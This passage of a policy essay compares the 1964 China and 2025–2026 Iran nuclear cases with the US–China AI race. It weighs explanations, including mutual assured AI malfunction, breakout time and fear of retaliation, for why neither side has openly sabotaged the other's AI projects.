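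Iran could do much less harm to its attackers than China could. After the 2025 strikes it fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, but Trump said Iran had given a warning first. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* takes this as a sign that Iran wanted to avoid escalation. In 2026 Iran retaliated more widely, including against Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, but it had no nuclear weapons with which to threaten American cities.

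NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Iran was building up missiles and drones as a conventional "shield" around its nuclear programme. This was one of several explanations he gave for the war. If he was sincere, Washington attacked partly because it feared that the threat of retaliation would soon make an attack too dangerous. China has had a nuclear deterrent for decades, which could explain why the United States has not openly attacked its AI projects.

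The danger from Iran was less clear than Trump suggested. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* reports that on 2 March 2026 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, said the agency saw no structured programme to build nuclear weapons. But Iran did have about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a measurable stockpile with an obvious potential military use. There is no comparable measure of how close an AI laboratory is to superintelligence.

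The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* concludes that the strikes probably destroyed many of Iran's roughly 18,000 operating centrifuges but left most of the enriched uranium intact under the rubble. After the 2025 attack, American analysts estimated that Iran would need up to a year to build a bomb. Two months of war in 2026 did not change that estimate, according to The Express Tribune's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. A ceasefire and a memorandum in June halted the large-scale fighting, but the two sides have since traded more strikes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran*.

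By October 2026, the IAEA had not detected any work to rebuild Iran's damaged nuclear facilities. Fear of another attack is a plausible reason, which gives defenders of MAIM some encouragement. But the earlier threat of attack had not stopped Iran from enriching uranium.

### Which case the United States and China resemble

| Condition | China's nuclear programme, 1964 | Iran's nuclear programme, 2025–2026 | American and Chinese AI, 2026 |
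|---|---|---|---|
| Target's power to retaliate | No nuclear weapons; Taiwan and American bases in reach | No nuclear weapons; missiles and drones | Nuclear weapons on both sides |
| Clarity of the threat | A bomb was coming, but officials disagreed about its importance | A large uranium stockpile, but no visible weapons programme | No agreed measure of the danger |
| Intelligence | Incomplete and partly wrong | Main sites known; uranium unverified since June 2025 | Good on large sites, poor on the work inside |
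| Partners | Moscow refused; Taiwan was willing | The United States and Israel acted together | No known partner for an attack |
| Likely delay | Four to five years at best | A few months to a year | Two to three months if China destroyed the five largest American sites |

Today's rivalry is much closer to the China case. An attacker would now face a nuclear-armed target and would have to justify to other countries why it had bombed a business. It could also expect a shorter delay than Washington would have gained from the strike it rejected in 1964.

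However, the comparison doesn't show that the threat of retaliation was decisive. Neither China in 1964 nor Iran in 2025 had nuclear weapons, yet Washington attacked only Iran. One important difference was how dangerous leaders thought the target was. Robert Johnson's studies gave President Johnson reason to think the United States could live with a Chinese bomb, whereas Trump treated an Iranian one as intolerable, on disputed evidence. Partners also mattered, since Israel was eager to attack Iran in 2025, while Moscow was not eager to attack China in 1964.

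Superintelligence could give leaders a stronger motive to attack than either nuclear programme did. American officials in 1964 didn't think China's first bomb would let it disarm the United States. A government that expected AI to let a rival disarm it would have much more reason to accept the risks of an attack.

### MAIM as a later stage

If leaders became that worried, MAIM could still emerge. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI describe a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening each other's projects. They say the present is closer to their "Light-Touch" scenario, in which private companies develop AI with little government intervention. They expect governments to get more involved as AI becomes more important militarily and economically, but are quite uncertain whether a sabotage regime would follow.

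Such a regime would be stable only if a country could detect and stop a forbidden project before it got too far. Barnett and Scher use "breakout time" to mean how long a project needs to advance secretly past the permitted level. If spies take two months to notice a project and their government takes another month to disable it, a breakout time of six months leaves three months for delays, but with a breakout time of two months the threat is useless because sabotage would come too late.

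AI progress could shorten the breakout time, because a country with AIs that can automate research might advance quickly even with limited computing power. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries might therefore have to delete such systems and return to weaker ones, which would be hard to verify. Laboratories would also need security that could keep out terrorists but not a rival government. Even then, repeated sabotage might stop working as each side learned to block the other's methods.

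Mazarr thinks such a regime would be dangerous even if countries managed to establish it. He, Rehman and Mueller warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively but can't tell when the critical moment has arrived. He also argues that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then prevent the attack, which would push a worried rival to act early.

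Small risks of error would add up. Suppose each government reviewed the other's progress once a month, and each review had an independent 1% chance of leading to a mistaken attack. The chance of at least one such attack within a year would be 21%.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even choose preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models. They blame such dangers on the race itself, and their remedy is an escalation ladder backed by inspections. Nobody has tested that remedy on two frightened nuclear powers, and the absence of open attacks in 2026 is little evidence of how it would perform.

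### How well the explanations fit

| Explanation | Facts that fit | Facts that fit badly or are missing |
|---|---|---|
| No bid yet | Nobody has begun a full recursion | No public warnings as companies announce plans to automate research |
| Disbelief | Trump calls the danger a hoax; Beijing emphasises applying AI | Xi has warned about losing control of AI |
| Fear of retaliation | Both countries have nuclear weapons; known hostile acts are covert or economic | Little sign that either government wants to attack AI projects |
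| Secrecy | Both governments have capable hackers and spies | No known pattern of unexplained setbacks |
| Keeping up | Small gap between models; widespread copying; heavy spending | Chip controls may widen the gap |
| MAIM | Large, exposed data centres and no open attacks | No known slowdown from fear of sabotage; no public threat to attack AI projects |

Disbelief and keeping up are the explanations that fit best, and each makes the other more plausible. A government that can copy its rival's models within months has little reason to fear a permanent disadvantage. According to an article in Lawfare, weapons spread rapidly between countries even before the digital era, and AI capabilities will spread faster because they are easier to copy.

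Another plausible explanation is that neither country has made a bid for AI dominance. In July 2025, *Against racing to AGI* cast doubt on whether a race to AGI was under way. But this explains only why nobody has attacked yet.

Secret sabotage is impossible to rule out. If it is happening, it has not prevented rapid progress in either country, and a victim that doesn't notice it has no reason to change its plans.

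Fear of retaliation would probably prevent many open attacks if either government wanted to make them, but there is little evidence that either does. This fear would matter more if Chinese leaders became convinced that the United States was close to building superintelligence. They would then have a strong motive to stop it, and American nuclear weapons would give them an equally strong reason to try theft or untraceable sabotage before using missiles.
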